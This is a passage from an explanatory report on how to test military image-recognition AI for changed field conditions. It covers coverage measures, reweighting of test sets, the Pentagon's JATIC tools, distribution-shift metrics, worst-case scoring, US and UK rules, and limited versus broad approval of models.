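If 400 pairs occur in the field and 60 of them are missing from the training data, the result is 15%. Swapping the two datasets can give a different number, because the training data may contain many pairs that never occur in the field. Testers can also replace the training set with the test set to find which field conditions they have not tested.

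*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* points out that government testers may not have a company's training images. But for this calculation they need only a list of the conditions in those images, and a contract could require the company to supply that list.

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to overhead images of aircraft in California. A model trained in the south lost accuracy in the north, but a model trained in the north did not lose accuracy in the south, even though the northern dataset was smaller. Set-difference coverage showed that the northern images contained more feature combinations missing from the southern images than the reverse, which may explain the difference.

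In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues used coverage to choose test sets of handwritten digits, and found that it could select sets that were harder for a model. Both results are promising, but two regions and a set of digits are little evidence that the measure would predict how much performance a model loses in war. The measure also ignores quantity, so one picture of a tank in fog counts as much as a thousand.

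### Reweighting to the expected mix

A finished test set will rarely match the expected field frequencies exactly. Testers can correct the score by giving each image a weight:

w = expected share of its condition in the field / share of its condition in the test set

Take 1,000 images that are 90% desert and 10% snow, and a deployment that is expected to be 80% snow. Each desert image gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and each snow image gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The corrected score now depends mostly on 100 snow images. The effective sample size shows the cost:

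(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 6,444 ≈ 155

The earlier model identified 95% of vehicles in desert and 40% in snow. Its corrected accuracy is 51%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The standard error would be 1.6 points if the 1,000 test images had the same mix of terrain as the field. If testers had collected 500 images of each terrain, the effective sample size would have been 735 images, so an even split is a sensible choice when nobody knows where the next deployment will be.

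van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a way to reduce this noise. They train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce many synthetic examples with the expected mix, and score the original model on those. They repeat this with several generative models, and the spread of the results gives an error range. In their experiments, the method estimated performance on small groups and under shifts more accurately than real test data alone.

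The work mainly concerns tables of records, such as people's age and income, so its success may not carry over to images. The method also assumes that everything else about an example keeps the same relationship to the factor that shifts. A generator trained on 100 snow images might fill small gaps between them, but it can't add an effect of snow that appears in none of them.

### The Pentagon's test tools

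Testers can automate several of these checks with software from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). *CDAO JATIC*, a page by the JATIC developer Kitware, describes military AI testing as fragmented, with each programme building its own tools. The CDAO website still listed JATIC among its testing resources in July 2026.

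OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes the DataEval tools and the Natural Robustness Toolkit. The explanation toolkit appears in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024).

| Tool | What it does | Example of a fault it could help to find |
|---|---|---|
| DataEval: bias | Looks for correlations that could teach a model shortcuts | Every tank stands on the same field |
| DataEval: cleaning | Finds duplicates, outliers and low-quality data | Repeated video frames |
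| DataEval: feasibility | Estimates the error that no model could avoid on the data | Fighters and civilians drive identical pickups |
| DataEval: shift | Compares operational data with training data | A new camera changes the contrast |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Alters images using models of sensors | A model fails when the picture blurs |
| XAI Toolkit | Maps which parts of an image affect the answer | A model relies on the grass |

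CDAO also lists two tools for deliberate attacks on a model, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory. MetroStar, a contractor, says the programme's areas of work include separate scores for subclasses, detection of label errors, and effects such as rain and snow.

These tools analyse only the data testers supply. The shift tool needs images from the field, and no tool can detect that a test set lacks a launcher nobody knows about. Some changes are also hard to see in the data that are easiest to collect, as Cody and colleagues found with a hydraulic actuator, a machine part moved by fluid pressure. Their classifier told a healthy actuator from a damaged one with 98% accuracy. After engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did barely better than guessing.

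Cody and colleagues measured the change with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

H = √[½ × Σ(√p − √q)²]

Here p and q are the shares of each kind of input before and after the change. For example, the distance between a mix of 90% desert and 10% snow and a mix of 20% desert and 80% snow is 0.54. After the rebuild, the sensor readings from the healthy actuator shifted by only 0.22, while those from the damaged one shifted by 0.54. In service, engineers would normally have readings only from healthy machines, so they would have underestimated the change. Similarly, most drone video contains no target, so a comparison of unlabelled video could find almost no shift even if the enemy had altered all its vehicles.

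The estimates also needed at least 300 to 350 samples from the rebuilt actuator before they stabilised. Cody and colleagues propose using such distances to help decide whether to send a model on a mission, but the evidence is still too weak for a distance to replace labelled field images.

### Average scores and worst conditions

Once the results are in, testers have to decide how to summarise them. Compare the earlier model, A, with a steadier one, B:

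| Model | Desert | Snow | Average, 90% desert | Average, 80% snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 51% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 76% |

Model A has the higher average as long as snow makes up less than 30% of the field. A buyer who is confident of fighting in a desert should choose it, because B would make four times as many errors there. If the buyer can't predict the terrain, B's worst result of 75% is a strong reason to choose B.

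An average can also hide poor performance in the worst condition, as it did with the satellite images of Africa. An enemy who learns of such a weakness can seek out the conditions that produce it, so those conditions may become more common in the field.

The lowest score across conditions is more sensitive to noise than the average. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 24 conditions, and each condition is tested with 50 independent images, the lowest score will typically be about 82% by chance. Before rejecting a model, testers should retest it on new images from the condition where it scored lowest. Requiring a high minimum can also tempt programme staff to leave out difficult conditions, so the buyer should set the list of conditions before testing starts.

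When testers alter images, for example by adding noise, Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both the average result and the result under the most misleading alterations. The worst-case result can reveal a weakness even if nobody expects an enemy to exploit it, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary noise will cause an error. They also allow the required score to be lower for data from a very different sensor or threat than for data close to the design conditions.

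The most useful report is a table with a row for each condition, including those without data. Each row should give the number of independent recordings, the recall, the false-alarm rate and the uncertainty, so that buyers can calculate an average for the mix of conditions they expect. The report should also include the background-only score, the dates of the recordings and an expiry date.

### What US and UK rules require

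The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. If an approved weapon's operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the directive requires a new review by senior officials. This comes close to limiting approval to the tested conditions, but "substantially" leaves room for judgement. The directive covers only weapons, so a model that just sorts images for analysts would not need the senior review.

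Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described that version as the most recent in March 2026, and it was still on the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, in August. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's newer name.)

DoD Manual 5000.101, the operational-test manual for AI, has applied since December 2024. It provides for a dataset that only the testers hold, which directly addresses leakage. But secrecy alone doesn't make data representative, since a hidden test set can also be 90% desert data. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no replacement for the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98, in its entries up to April 2026.

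Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024 to put its 2022 AI principles into practice. The reliability principle requires the ministry to keep reviewing and testing a system's performance, particularly when it deploys the system in a new context, which would seem to include a move from desert to snow.

Rules are of limited use without people and equipment to carry them out. The National Academies' report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee, of this type of testing, that "we are not classically trained to do this". The few examples the committee knew of, including Project Maven, were additions to systems already in service.

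The Air Force's usual testing process was designed for aircraft. Developmental testers check whether a design meets its specifications, then operational testers check whether ordinary crews can use it in realistic missions. The National Academies concluded that this separation fails for AI, because a deployed model is certain to encounter conditions missing from its training data and will need retraining. Each new version then has to be tested under both the old and the new conditions.

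That cycle depends on hardware as well as policy. Aircraft have to record sensor data in a form developers can use and send the data back, and the National Academies want programme offices to include this in their requirements. Commercial retraining systems often assume a constant, fast data link, which a forward base may not have during a war. The finding is now three years old, and the Pentagon has since issued the operational-test manual and a guidebook on developmental testing of AI. Those documents fill gaps in written guidance, but they don't show that test units can now do the work.

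### Broad or limited approval

Brown and colleagues say that evaluators must tell users which conditions a test covered. An army can go further and approve the model only for those conditions. Flight testers similarly clear an aircraft for the speeds and altitudes at which they have flown it safely.

The case for broad approval is practical. Troops can't stop using a tool each time the weather changes, and a model with an unmeasured error rate may still be better than no model. A rule allowing use only in tested combinations would also be unworkable, since testing the 120 pairwise cases would permit use in only 0.4% of the 28,800 combinations.

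Limited approval is easier to justify than broad approval when an error could kill someone, because broad approval treats untested conditions as safe. Failures in this field have often been large. For example, the US Air Force's missile-recognition program was usually wrong with a new sensor and angle, but its confidence stayed high.

An army could use the pairwise design to set rules between these extremes. If testers have measured acceptable results for the exact combination of conditions, the model can operate as approved. If they have tested every pair in the combination but never all the conditions together, an analyst checks each detection. If a condition or a pair of conditions is untested, as with a new camera, people can use the model's output to choose where to look but not to decide whether to fire.

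Software could apply most of these rules automatically, because a drone's crew knows the terrain, season, light, sensor and viewing angle before the model gives an answer. But if a model is approved for 20 types of vehicle, no one knows in advance whether the next vehicle will be one of them, so a person or another sensor still has to catch the ones that aren't.
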